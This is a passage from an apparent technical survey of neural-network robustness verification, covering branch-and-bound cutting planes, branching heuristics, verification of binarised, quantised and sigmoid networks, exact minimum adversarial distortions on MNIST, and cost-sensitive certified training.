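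GCP-CROWN, which took its cuts from a MILP solver, showed that bound propagation can use such inequalities if each gets its own multiplier, as splits do in β-CROWN. BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, derives its cuts from finished cases. A cut with fewer units excludes more combinations, so BICCOS scores each split by its influence on the bound and uses the scores to shorten the cut. It also explores several search trees to collect more cuts, and can find hundreds in one run.

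Cuts and multipliers improve the final margin, but the limits on hidden units usually keep their values from before the first split. Recomputing them for every case takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per case on one network. Its faster alternative shrinks the box of allowed pixel values and re-evaluates the stored linear bounds on the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds.

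In the stuck case from earlier, the box allows x₁ from 0.49 to 0.55 and x₂ from 0.41 to 0.47, and the split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Since x₂ is at most 0.47, x₁ must be at least 0.53. Likewise, since x₁ is at most 0.55, x₂ must be at least 0.45. This smaller box has a ninth of the original area. The margin on it is at least 0.05, the same bound as with the best β, and the range of h₁ narrows from 0.02–0.14 to 0.06–0.10. In a deeper network, the next layer's limits would tighten as well.

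Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because a box around the remaining images usually contains some that violate the condition. Complete clipping uses the condition itself, with a multiplier for each bound it tightens. For a single condition, the best multiplier is always 0 or a value that makes some pixel's coefficient zero (1.5 in the example), so sorting those values finds it exactly. With several conditions, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. A round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU and was about as accurate as Gurobi stopped after ten iterations, which took 2.47 seconds. On some benchmarks, clipping cut the number of cases by up to 96%.

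### What happens before any branching

Bounds alone can't produce a witness. If the ball contains an adversarial image, the case containing that image never gets a positive bound, however often the verifier splits. So most verifiers run an attack first. α,β-CROWN runs PGD, then tries bounds without splitting, and only then branches. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) tested α,β-CROWN on four sets of queries about colour photographs. The attack found every witness it returned, in 2.4 seconds or less on average. The UNSAT verdicts took between 5 and 31 seconds. A verifier can also search for witnesses during branching, as the procedure in De Palma and colleagues' paper does before it bounds each case.

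After the attack, the verifier can bound the margins Z₇ − Z_k for all nine wrong labels k at once. The margins' weights on the last hidden layer form a matrix with nine rows, so one backward pass gives nine linear functions of the pixels. The limits on hidden units, which usually take the most computation, are the same for all nine. If all nine bounds are positive, the 7 is robust against every target. Otherwise, only the labels with bounds at or below zero need branching. Checking every target therefore takes much less computation than nine separate runs.

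The winning condition for a fixed target needs a different batch. One label that outscores 3 throughout the ball is enough to prove that 3 can't win, and that label need not be 7. In the toy network at ε = 0.08, the pairwise query for B needed a split. But C − B equals 0.15 − 0.5h₂, which is at least 0.07, so C always beats B and the winning query is UNSAT without a split. (Subtracting the two logits' separate ranges would have given a lower bound of −0.01.) If no single label beats 3 throughout the ball, different labels may still beat it in different parts, and the verifier can branch until each branch has a label that always beats 3.

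### Which unit to split

A useless split doubles the remaining work, because the verifier has to solve nearly the same problem twice. Each verifier therefore has a rule for choosing which unit to split next.

Neurify picks the unstable unit whose input has the largest effect on the output, measured by the gradient. It then checks both cases with a linear solver. With a limit of one hour per query, it settled all 500 queries on an MNIST network with two layers of 24 units, but timed out on 137 of 500 with two layers of 512. On a convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, the benefit of splitting depended strongly on the size of the ball. These are the numbers of images, out of 100, that stayed open:

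| Change allowed, in grey levels | Linear bounds only | With splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

Medium-sized balls are the hardest to decide, because proofs are easy in small balls and counterexamples are so common in large ones that the solver soon finds one.

Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *PEREGRiNN*, instead use the error in the relaxation to choose which unit to split. Their solver minimises the total gap between each unit's relaxed output and its input, weighting the layers so that the remaining gaps collect in the earliest unsplit layer. It then splits the unit with the largest gap in that layer. In their tests, this rule beat both a random choice and the opposite rule. On 300 robustness queries for MNIST networks with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs, at ε = 0.02 and 0.05, PEREGRiNN solved 206 within 300 seconds on a single processor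 core, compared with 172 for nnenum, 159 for Venus, 149 for Neurify and 125 for Marabou. Neurify solved the easy queries fastest but then made almost no further progress.

Two later rules choose the unit whose split is expected to raise the final bound most. BaBSR estimates the gain for every unstable unit with a formula that is quick to compute. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB), which α,β-CROWN uses, takes the few candidates that BaBSR scores highest, computes actual bounds for both cases of each, and picks the candidate with the best bounds.

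In July 2026, Davis, Zhou and colleagues extended this in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* by simulating two levels of splits for each candidate. In Marabou they tried ten candidates at each of the first five levels of the search, where a poor choice slows it most, and used a faster rule below that. A candidate scores well if both of its cases settle many other units. If one case settles p units and the other q, the score is pq/(p + q + 1). Settling five units in each case scores 2.3, while settling nine in one and one in the other scores only 0.8, because the case that settles one unit would still be almost as hard as the problem before the split.

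Lookahead helped most on queries about wide regions of input space defined by activation patterns. On these, Marabou with BaBSR solved 30 of 235 queries without lookahead and 47 with it, or 57% more. The gains were far smaller on MNIST, with 500 queries per network and 30 minutes per query. The last two columns use pseudo-impact, Marabou's own branching rule, which estimates how much each split would change the sum of infeasibilities.

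| MNIST network | BaBSR | With lookahead | Pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers of 20 units | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| 4 layers of 256 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| 6 layers of 256 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

Over all four networks, lookahead raised the total by less than 2% with BaBSR and by less than 1% with pseudo-impact. In α,β-CROWN, it didn't change the number solved on an MNIST network trained on adversarial images, but the average time fell from 11.3 to 8.9 seconds. Either rule solved 141 of 200, and 107 of those needed branching.

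### Lemmas from trial splits

A trial split can also show that another unit needs no split. If unit 5 is on both when unit 2 is on and when unit 2 is off, then unit 5 is always on. This inference is sound as long as the bounds in both cases are valid, because every image falls under one of the cases. Davis and colleagues used such facts in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN. They considered them unsound there because a slightly tighter limit on a hidden unit can flip the slope that CROWN's rule picks, which can loosen the bounds. Looser bounds make such facts harder to find, but they don't make them false.

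Davis and Wu prove that this holds for any sound way of computing bounds, and they use it in both verifiers. Before the search, their method switches each unstable unit on and then off and computes quick bounds for each setting. It records every setting that the bounds rule out and every setting that forces another unit into one state. A SAT solver combines these facts, discards cases that contradict them and shortens the cuts that the verifier learns later. The method can repeat the trials whenever the search establishes new facts that hold for the whole query.

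On 251 MNIST queries with a limit of 20 minutes each, the lemmas helped far more than lookahead had:

| Marabou version | UNSAT | SAT | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| With learned cuts | 102 | 27 | 122 |
| With learned cuts and lemmas | 137 | 29 | 85 |

The trials took 19% of the running time on MNIST, with a median of 38 seconds per query and a maximum of more than eight minutes. The average time for an UNSAT verdict rose from 13 to 38 seconds. The 35 additional proofs probably account for part of that rise, since they include queries that had run out of time before. Davis and Wu tested α,β-CROWN only on colour photographs, where the lemmas added one to four proofs per 200 queries.

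## What changes for binarised, quantised and smooth networks?

The methods so far treat weights and hidden values as real numbers, and they rely on each ReLU being linear on both sides of zero. Networks built for phones and small chips often store numbers in a few bits, or even one, so real arithmetic doesn't describe them exactly. Networks with sigmoid units have no linear pieces.

### A neuron as a count

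In a binarised network, every weight and every hidden value is +1 or −1. A unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias b, and outputs +1 if the total is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Each weighted input is +1 if the input agrees with its weight and −1 if it doesn't. If m of the n inputs agree, the total is m − (n − m) + b, so the unit outputs +1 exactly when

m ≥ (n − b)/2.

Since m is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up to a whole number doesn't change the unit. This removes the real numbers without approximation.

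Take three inputs with weights +1, −1 and +1 and a bias of −0.4. The threshold is 3.4/2 = 1.7, which rounds up to 2. Let pᵢ mean "input i is +1" and o mean "the output is +1". The unit outputs +1 if at least two of p₁, ¬p₂ and p₃ are true:

o ⇔ (p₁ ∧ ¬p₂) ∨ (p₁ ∧ p₃) ∨ (¬p₂ ∧ p₃).

Any bias that is at least −1 and less than 1 gives the same formula. Many binarised networks also rescale each sum before taking its sign, which moves the threshold or turns "at least" into "at most".

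Comparing two logits works the same way. Inputs with the same weight for labels 3 and 7 cancel out, and the rest form another count with a threshold. The pairwise condition therefore adds one count, and the winning condition adds nine. An ordinary SAT solver, which handles only true/false variables, can decide the whole query.

The worst case is as hard as before. If weights can also be 0, so that a unit can ignore an input, a unit with threshold 1 can represent the clause "p or q or not r", and a final unit can require every clause to hold.

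### Counts as clauses

SAT solvers expect clauses, and six are enough for the three-input unit. Listing the combinations for "at least 50 of 100" would take more than 10²⁹. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, use a running count instead. Let lᵢ mean that input i agrees with its weight, and r(i, j) that at least j of the first i inputs agree. Then

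r(i, j) ⇔ r(i − 1, j) ∨ (lᵢ ∧ r(i − 1, j − 1)),

and the unit's output is r(100, 50). This takes about 5,000 extra variables.

Their MNIST network had hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 units and an accuracy of 95.7%. It first turns each pixel into +1 or −1, so a change to a pixel matters only if it carries the pixel across its threshold. The formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The queries were untargeted and covered 200 correctly classified images, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The table gives the number solved and the average time for those:

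| Change allowed, in grey levels | Integer programming | SAT | SAT in two parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 (32 s) | 180 (77 s) | 171 (34 s) |
| 3 | 148 (29 s) | 187 (78 s) | 181 (35 s) |
| 5 | 165 (29 s) | 191 (80 s) | 188 (36 s) |

The two-part search first finds hidden values that the first layer can produce from an allowed image, then tests whether the remaining layers can turn them into a wrong label. If those layers can't, the solver identifies the values responsible and excludes every combination that contains them.

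Even the largest of these balls, at five grey levels, has an ε of only about 0.02. Larger balls were probably easier because they contain more witnesses. Narodytska and colleagues counted proofs separately only for a variant of MNIST with photographs behind the digits. On that variant, the plain SAT method settled 191 images at one grey level, 138 of them with proofs. At five grey levels it settled 104, only 3 of them with proofs.

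*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) proposes saving work by letting units in a layer share parts of their counts. On an MNIST network with three layers of 100 units, one query tested whether two outputs could both be high. Sharing reduced the solving time from 136 to 54 seconds. A stricter version of the query timed out without sharing and took almost 11 minutes with it. Queries close to the border between SAT and UNSAT were the hardest to solve.

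### Counting inside the solver

In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) changed the SAT solver to handle counts directly. Their solver, MiniSatCS, tracks how many of each unit's inputs agree with their weights so far. In the three-input example, once the first and third inputs are known to be +1, the output must be +1 whatever the second is. If the output is −1 and the first input agrees with its weight, the other two must disagree with theirs. This made verification more than a hundred times faster than with the unmodified solver.

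Training affected verification time even more. Jia and Rinard's small convolutional network has the same shape as the 4,804-ReLU network that Tjeng and colleagues verified. A common way of setting weights to zero removed 81% of them overall but only 16% in the first layer. Verifying 40 test images at ε = 0.1 then took 756 seconds per image on average, and at least one hit the one-hour limit. Their alternative, BinMask, learns which weights to keep separately from their signs. It removed 84% of the weights, spread evenly over the layers, and the average time fell to 0.002 seconds. Test accuracy dropped only from 97.6% to 97.4%.

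A larger network needed a second measure, a training penalty on high thresholds. When a unit's threshold is low, a few known inputs are often enough to fix its output. At ε = 0.3, the penalty cut the average threshold from 148 to 2.7 and the solving time from 2,443 to 0.005 seconds, but test accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. So binarisation alone doesn't make a network easy to verify.

### The accuracy given up

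Jia and Rinard compared their networks with real-valued ones of the same shapes, which Xiao and colleagues had trained to be easy to verify. The solver had up to 120 seconds per image:

| Network | ε | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Mean time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, binarised | 0.1 | 97.4% | 89.3% | 0.016 s | 0% |
| Small, real-valued | 0.1 | 98.7% | 94.3% | 5.5 s | 0.05% |
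| Large, binarised | 0.1 | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 0% |
| Large, real-valued | 0.1 | 99.0% | 95.6% | 157 s | 0% |
| Small, binarised | 0.3 | 94.3% | 66.4% | 0.015 s | 0% |
| Small, real-valued | 0.3 | 97.3% | 80.7% | 7.1 s | 1.0% |
| Large, binarised | 0.3 | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 0% |
| Large, real-valued | 0.3 | 97.5% | 59.6% | 204 s | 24.1% |

Jia and Rinard call the certified accuracies comparable in most cases, but the small binarised network scores 5 points lower than the real-valued one at ε = 0.1 and 14 points lower at ε = 0.3. The large binarised network seems to do better at ε = 0.3, but verification of the real-valued network timed out on 24.1% of images, so its true certified accuracy could be anywhere from 59.6% to 83.7%. Xiao and colleagues also tested their large network on only the first 1,000 images. The speed advantage of binarised networks is much clearer, at 338 to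 about 1,700 times on MNIST, although the times for the real-valued networks come from Xiao and colleagues' paper rather than a rerun.

Exact answers are especially useful for binarised networks because PGD relies on gradients, and a unit that outputs only a sign has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. PGD therefore needs a substitute gradient, as it did against some of the defences broken in 2018. Jia and Rinard adjust the substitute during training to make the attack as strong as possible. The small binarised network at ε = 0.3 still classified 80.7% of images correctly under PGD, 14 points above its accuracy under exact verification. The real-valued network had a gap of about 11 points, so the missing gradient can't fully explain the binarised network's gap.

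Boolean formulas also make unusual queries easy to write. Jia and Rinard combined the small and large networks into a classifier that rejects an image unless both agree on its label. An attack must then make both networks choose the same wrong label for the same image. At ε = 0.3, such an attack exists for 17.2% of images, compared with 33.6% and 22.4% for the two networks alone. The solver took 0.003 seconds per image.

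### When rounding to 8 bits breaks a proof

A quantised network stores its weights and hidden values as short integers, often 8 bits long, and rounds after each step. Because of this rounding, a proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the quantised one.

The two-pixel network from earlier shows how. The original image (0.6, 0.4) has grey levels 153 and 102, and label C can't catch up with A until ε = 0.025. Now let an 8-bit version round every value to a multiple of 1/32. Moving each pixel by six grey levels, to 147 and 108, is a change of about 0.0235, so the proof covers it:

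| Value | Real-valued | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.576 | 18/32 |
| x₂ | 0.424 | 14/32 |
| A = x₁ − x₂ | 0.153 | 4/32 |
| C = 0.15 (h₂ is 0) | 0.150 | 5/32 |

The real-valued network still predicts A, while the rounded one predicts C. At the original image both predict A.

A proof does carry over if its margin is large enough. If rounding shifts no logit by more than τ for any allowed image, the true label's logit can fall by at most τ and the target's can rise by at most τ, so a margin above 2τ stays positive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Quantum Optimization*, prove this rule for networks before and after pruning, but the argument doesn't depend on what shifted the logits. In the example, A moved by 0.028, so τ is at least 0.028 and the margin would have to exceed 0.056. The rule can't be applied there,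 because even the unaltered image has a margin of only 0.05.

Below that margin, the verifier has to model the integer arithmetic itself. A bit-vector encoding represents an 8-bit number with eight true-or-false variables, and each addition or multiplication with the logic circuit that computes it, including rounding and overflow. Mirco Giacobbe, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner tested this encoding on an MNIST classifier in 2020. They showed that quantisation can create or remove adversarial examples, and so can adding bits. Verifiers for real-valued networks often gave wrong results for the quantised versions. A later tool, QVIP, encodes the same arithmetic as integer linear constraints.

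With a fixed width such as 8 bits, the problem stays in NP, because an adversarial image is always a short certificate. In 2021 Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that a more general version is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are harder than anything in NP. The general version lets the length of the numbers grow with the problem, so the result doesn't apply directly to 8-bit networks.

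### Why curves have no final case

A sigmoid unit computes σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Splitting every ReLU leaves only linear constraints, but splitting a sigmoid's range produces two shorter curves. The bounds on each curve are tighter but still leave a gap, so a query whose margin is smaller than that gap stays undecided.

Li and colleagues replace the curve with steps. They cut the range of z into segments and bound σ on each one by its values at the two ends. Suppose that the true label leads the target by

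0.3 + σ(z) − σ(z + 1), with z between −2 and 2.

On a segment from a to b, this is at least 0.3 + σ(a) − σ(b + 1). Taking the worst segment gives these lower bounds:

| Segments | Lower bound on the lead |
|---|---|
| 4 | −0.162 |
| 8 | −0.054 |
| 16 | −0.002 |
| 32 | +0.026 |
| 64 | +0.041 |

The true minimum is 0.055, so 32 segments give a proof and 16 don't. In a full network, the solver also has to choose a segment for every unit, much as it chooses on or off for a ReLU.

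Li and colleagues prove that the error in the margin is at most C·Δ, where Δ is the width of the widest segment and C depends on the weights and the steepness of the units. If the true minimum margin is m*, any Δ below |m*|/(2C) guarantees a verdict. They call this property asymptotic completeness. Any query with nonzero m* can be decided with enough segments, but no single number works for all queries. C multiplies the effects of successive layers, so in a deep network the guarantee may require far more segments than the query needs.

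### Sigmoid digits and Ising machines

In March 2026 Li and colleagues tested the steps on an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 sigmoids, and ten outputs. They used 100 images, split evenly among the digits. As they raised ε from 0.02 to 0.18, the share of images on which the network was truly robust fell from 94% to 1%. As the number of segments per unit rose from 2 to 64, the share of images with a definite verdict approached 100% at every ε.

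The paper's model sizes for this network can't be right. It lists 930 non-zero coefficients at two segments, but the first layer alone has 784 × 64 = 50,176 weights. The reported sizes therefore don't show how the method would scale on MNIST.

Most of the team works at Beijing QBoson Quantum Technology, and the larger aim is to run such queries on an Ising machine, a physical device that searches for the lowest value of a quadratic function of many two-state variables. Their machine uses pulses of light. They report results from it only for Iris, a dataset with four measurements per flower, where it took 1.8 to 12 milliseconds per query and the conventional solver Gurobi took 0.3 to 1.2 milliseconds. In a second experiment, on banknote data, they count calls to the machine, but Gurobi solved those problems instead. For MNIST, they don't name a solver or report any hardware run.

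On the Iris network with ReLUs, the machine found the same number of vulnerable flowers as Gurobi at every ε. On the sigmoid version, it found 52 of 53 at one setting. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume a solver that always reaches the true minimum, which a physical machine may not do. So the machine, like PGD, can supply a witness but can't justify an UNSAT verdict.

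## How far must a digit be changed to reach each label?

Finding the exact minimum distortion for a target label requires a complete verifier and a network small enough for that verifier to finish. An attack gives only an upper bound on this distortion, and an incomplete verifier gives only a lower bound.

### Ninety searches on a small network

Carlini and colleagues arbitrarily chose ten MNIST test images and paired each with its nine wrong labels, which makes 90 searches. They ran these on their small network, which has three layers with 24 hidden units in each, and on a hardened copy that they had trained on adversarial images by Mądry's method. Starting from the Carlini-Wagner attack's distance, Reluplex bisected until it knew the minimum to within 0.001 or ran out of time. These are the results for the finished searches:

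| Network | Distance | Finished | Attack (mean) | Minimum (mean) | Attack's average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Hardened | L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Plain | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Hardened | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the percentages from the individual searches, so it can't be calculated from the two means beside it. The 34.9% comes from only six searches, too few to make it reliable, and Carlini and colleagues draw no conclusion from that row.

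An L-infinity minimum of 0.038 changes each pixel by at most about ten grey levels, which is hard to see. This figure is probably too low for an average digit and an average wrong label, because it comes from the searches that finished on the plain network, and Reluplex mostly finished when there was an adversarial image nearby. The attack's mean distance over all 90 searches was 0.063, which implies about 0.078 for the 52 that ran out of time.

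### How close the attack came

The attack's distance exceeds the minimum by 12% on average, which suggests that the attack usually ends up near the closest adversarial image. Carlini and colleagues take this as support for Mądry's conjecture that gradient attacks do about as well as any attack can. But in many searches, the closest image was 30% or 40% nearer to the original digit than the one the attack found. If the attack turns a 7 into a 3 at a distance of 0.10, the true minimum may well be 0.09, but it could be 0.06.

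These misses came from local minima. When Carlini and colleagues first moved the original image a small step towards the closest adversarial image, gradient descent found it. Restarting the attack from random nearby points didn't help much.

The misses also cluster by image. For a 9 on the hardened network, the closest images were 21% to 47% nearer to the original than those the attack found, depending on the target. For the worst such digits, the gradient at first led away from the closest image for most of the nine targets. The 90 searches are not 90 independent tests of the attack, because one difficult digit can cause misses in nine of them.

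### Did training on adversarial images move them away?

Reluplex finished 35 of the L-infinity searches on both networks. In these, the mean minimum change rose from 0.039 on the plain network to 0.165 on the hardened one. The second mean is 4.23 times the first, which is an increase of 323%, not the 423% that Carlini and colleagues report.

This training moved the closest adversarial images further away, and no future attack can find closer ones for these 35 pairs of image and target. The attack's distances exceeded the true minimum by about the same percentage on both networks (12.3% and 11.2%), so the training hadn't simply made the closest images harder to find. Defensive distillation, by contrast, had made attacks fail without removing the adversarial images. Carlini and colleagues believed they were the first to prove such an improvement for a defence designed without proofs in mind.

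In 7 of the 35 searches, the closest adversarial image was nearer after the training, by 12.8% on average. The factor of 4.23 may be too high for digits in general, because almost all of the 35 searches are cases where the plain network had an adversarial image close by. Over all 90 searches, the mean distance rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3. This factor is an unproven estimate, because for searches that didn't finish it uses the nearest image known at the time limit, which gives only an upper bound on the distance.

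Reluplex finished more than twice as many searches on the hardened network, which is odd because it had to examine larger balls there. Carlini and colleagues suspected that this network relies less on its ReLUs switching between their two cases. They counted the ReLUs that switch between the original image and the adversarial one, and found no significant difference between the networks. This doesn't rule out their explanation, because a solver's work depends on all the ReLUs that could switch anywhere in the ball, and comparing two images can't identify all of them.

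### How far short do quick proofs fall?

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared exact minima with the distances that faster, incomplete methods can certify. They used two MNIST networks, of two and three layers with 20 units per layer, because Reluplex couldn't cope with much more. For each image they tried three targets: the label with the second-highest score (the runner-up), a random wrong label, and the label with the lowest score. The table gives mean L-infinity distances over 100 images:

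| Network | Target | Best certified distance | Exact minimum | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Runner-up | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Two layers | Random | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| Two layers | Least likely | 0.046 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| Three layers | Runner-up | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| Three layers | Random | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| Three layers | Least likely | 0.033 | 0.104 | 0.112 |

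The attack's mean distance is 4% to 19% above the exact mean, in line with the 90-search experiment. The certified distances are less than half the exact minimum in every row.

Tjeng and colleagues confirmed this on the same two networks with MIPVerify, and let every search run to the end, so their averages don't favour easy cases. They point out that if such a network were robust up to ε = 0.1, the quick methods could verify it only up to about 0.05. MIPVerify also found exact L1 and L2 minima, for which Weng and colleagues had no Reluplex figures. The certified distances fell well short of these minima too, especially on the deeper network. MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex in the L-infinity searches, but Tjeng and colleagues took Reluplex's times from Weng and colleagues, so part of the difference may be due to different computers.

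The best certified distances in the table come from linear programs. Weng and colleagues' two methods, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, are less exact but over 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Fast-Lin bounds each unstable ReLU with parallel lines above and below it, a form of linear bound that CROWN later refined. Fast-Lip divides the true label's lead over the target by the fastest rate at which that lead could shrink.

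The two-pixel network shows how Fast-Lip loses precision. At the original image, A's score leads B's by 0.2. If the second hidden unit is off, the lead changes at a rate of 1 with each pixel. If it is on, the lead doesn't depend on x₁ and changes at a rate of 2 with x₂. In both cases the rates add up to 2. Fast-Lip takes the worst rate for each pixel separately, 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and certifies a distance of 0.2/3 = 0.067. But no image has both worst rates, so B's score can't reach A's until the distance is 0.10.

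Part of the shortfall may come from a difference in conditions rather than from loose bounds. The quick methods certify the pairwise condition, that the target's logit stays below the true label's, whereas Tjeng and colleagues' exact minimum requires the target to be the prediction. For target B in the toy network, the certified distance is 0.067, the pairwise minimum is 0.10 and the minimum for B to be the prediction is 0.15. Loose bounds therefore account for a factor of 1.5, and the change of condition for another 1.5. On MNIST, the change of condition should matter least for the runner-up, which has few other labels to overtake, and the shortfall is smallest there. But runner-up searches also involve smaller balls, which make the bounds tighter, so we can't separate the two effects using the averages.

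For larger networks, Weng and colleagues had no exact values, only bounds on the mean change needed to reach a random target label. With layers of 1,024 units, the best proof gave a lower bound of 0.034 on a two-layer network, and the attack gave an upper bound of 0.129. On a three-layer network, the bounds were 0.024 and 0.148. The upper bound is about four times the lower bound in the first case and six times in the second. These results predate β-CROWN, which would narrow the range by splitting cases.

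Weng and colleagues also proved that approximating the minimum can be as hard as finding it. Unless NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, no fast algorithm can guarantee, for every network, a lower bound within a factor of about ln n of the L1 minimum, where n is the number of units. They showed this by translating set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the given sets as possible, into a verification problem. Set cover is known to be hard to approximate even roughly. Like the NP-completeness proof, this result concerns the worst case.

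### Which wrong label should a test use?

In the table above, the least likely label is 2.5 to 2.8 times as far away as the runner-up on the same network. Reporting only the distance to the least likely label could therefore make the same network look more than twice as robust.

Testing all nine wrong labels gives the fullest answer but takes nine searches per image. Each search finds the smallest change that produces its target label. The smallest of these nine distances is the distance to the nearest image with any wrong label, and the full list shows which wrong labels can be reached with a small change.

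Testing one random wrong label per image takes a ninth of the computation needed to test all nine. Averaged over many images, the result estimates the distance to an average wrong label, but it gives little information about the distance to the easiest one. On Weng and colleagues' two-layer network, the mean distance was 0.078 for random targets and 0.041 for runners-up.

The runner-up isn't always the easiest target. Suppose 7 has the highest score, with 9 two points behind and 3 three points behind. If 9 can gain at most ten points per unit of ε and 3 can gain thirty, the runner-up, 9, needs ε = 0.2 to catch up, but 3 needs only 0.1. The exact minimum ε for the runner-up is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the nearest wrong label.

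The choice of target also affects how much computation the solver needs. With a fixed ball, the least likely label is usually the easiest to rule out, because its logit starts furthest behind. A search for the minimum change, however, has to enlarge the ball until the label becomes reachable, and more ReLUs are unstable in a larger ball. This would explain why most of the unfinished searches on Carlini and colleagues' plain network had distant targets. Proof rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if both the target rule and ε match.

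None of these rules shows whether a 7 can be changed so that it is labeled 3. The label 3 may be the runner-up for one 7 and the least likely label for another, so an average over 7s with 3 as the target mixes easy and hard cases.

### Which digits are close to each other?

Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, broke robustness down by pairs of digits. They took a convolutional network of the same shape as the smaller one that MIPVerify had checked and trained it for proofs at ε = 0.2. It mislabelled 3.39% of the test images. For each digit and each wrong label, they then computed the share of images that a linear relaxation could not certify against that label:

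| True digit | Target label | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.26% |
| 0 | 2 | 0.92% |
| 6 | 5 | 3.55% |
| 9 | 4 | 10% |
| 4 | 9 | 10.08% |

The pattern roughly matches how similar the digits look to people, since a 4 looks more like a 9 than a 1 does. Some digits are also more fragile overall. Zhang and Evans could not certify 22.28% of the 8s against every other label, compared with 3.67% of the 0s.

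These shares are upper limits on the share of digits that an attacker could change, because they include images for which the proof was merely too weak. For a network with ordinary training, the share was 100% for all 90 pairs, which mostly reflects how loose the bounds are at ε = 0.2. Even after training for proofs, the gap between the certified limit and the exact figure can be large. On another network with this shape, training method and ε, the best certified limit on the adversarial error was 17.50%, but Tjeng and colleagues found that the exact figure was 10.68%, so about two fifths of the apparent failures were not real. If the bounds are looser for some pairs than for others, the ranking of pairs could also change. Averaging the exact minimum for each pair over many images would settle the ranking, but ten images are too few.

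### When some misreadings cost more than others

A forger altering the amount on a cheque gains by turning a 3 into a 9, but not by turning it into a 2. Training that treats all 90 misreadings alike uses some of the network's capacity to prevent harmless ones. Zhang and Evans instead use a ten-by-ten cost matrix C, where Cⱼₖ is the cost if an attacker gets a digit j read as k. An image of j is cost-sensitive robust if a certificate proves that no allowed change makes the network prefer a label with a nonzero cost. If C₇₃ is the only nonzero entry, this is the pairwise proof that no allowed change turns a 7 into a 3.

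Their training loss adds a penalty to the ordinary classification loss. For an image of digit j, the penalty is

log(1 + Σₖ Cⱼₖ · e^(−Jₖ)),

where Jₖ is the certified lower bound on the lead of j over label k. With a single cost of 1, a bound of +3 adds only 0.05 to the loss, and a bound of −3 adds 3.05. Training therefore pushes the bound up where it is negative and mostly leaves it alone where it is comfortably positive. Labels with zero cost drop out of the sum, and higher costs get more weight. The penalties are averaged within each digit, and a constant α, chosen on held-out training images, weights them against ordinary accuracy.

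Zhang and Evans trained a separate network for each task and compared it with the network trained against all misreadings. The shares below are again the images without a certificate at ε = 0.2:

| Misreadings that count | Trained against all | Trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 as 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| 6 as 5 | 3.55% | 0.42% |
| 4 as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
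| Any other digit as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% |
| The ten most vulnerable pairs | 11.14% | 7.02% |
| Odd digits as any other digit | 14.45% | 9.97% |

For 4s read as 9s, the number of images without a certificate fell from 99 to 10 out of 982. The closeness of 4 and 9 in the earlier table therefore depends partly on training, since a network of the same size can keep them apart better when its training concentrates on that. The gains shrink as the task counts more kinds of misreading. Ordinary accuracy barely changed. Error rates were between 2.49% and 3.52% across all the tasks of this kind, compared with 3.39% for the comparison network.

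The comparison somewhat favours the specialised networks, since the other network was trained to resist all 90 misreadings at once. The loss also doesn't train a specialised network to resist misreadings with zero cost, so the network may be easier to fool if the attacker will accept any wrong label. The method is useful only if the cost matrix covers every misreading the attacker might want.

For the cheque example, Zhang and Evans set the cost to the square of the difference between the digits. In one version, only increases count, so reading a 3 as a 7 costs 16 and the reverse costs nothing. The average cost per image fell from 2.245 to 0.947. In the opposite version, where reading a 7 as a 3 costs 16, it fell from 3.344 to 1.549. The cost for an image is the sum over all the labels that the proof can't exclude. A forged digit gets only one label, so this sum overstates the harm of a single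 forgery.

### Cost matrices for larger networks

Zhang and Evans's linear relaxation is too slow for large networks. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced it with a statistical method. A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network gives most often. If the top label has probability p and the target label has probability q, no change with an L2 size below

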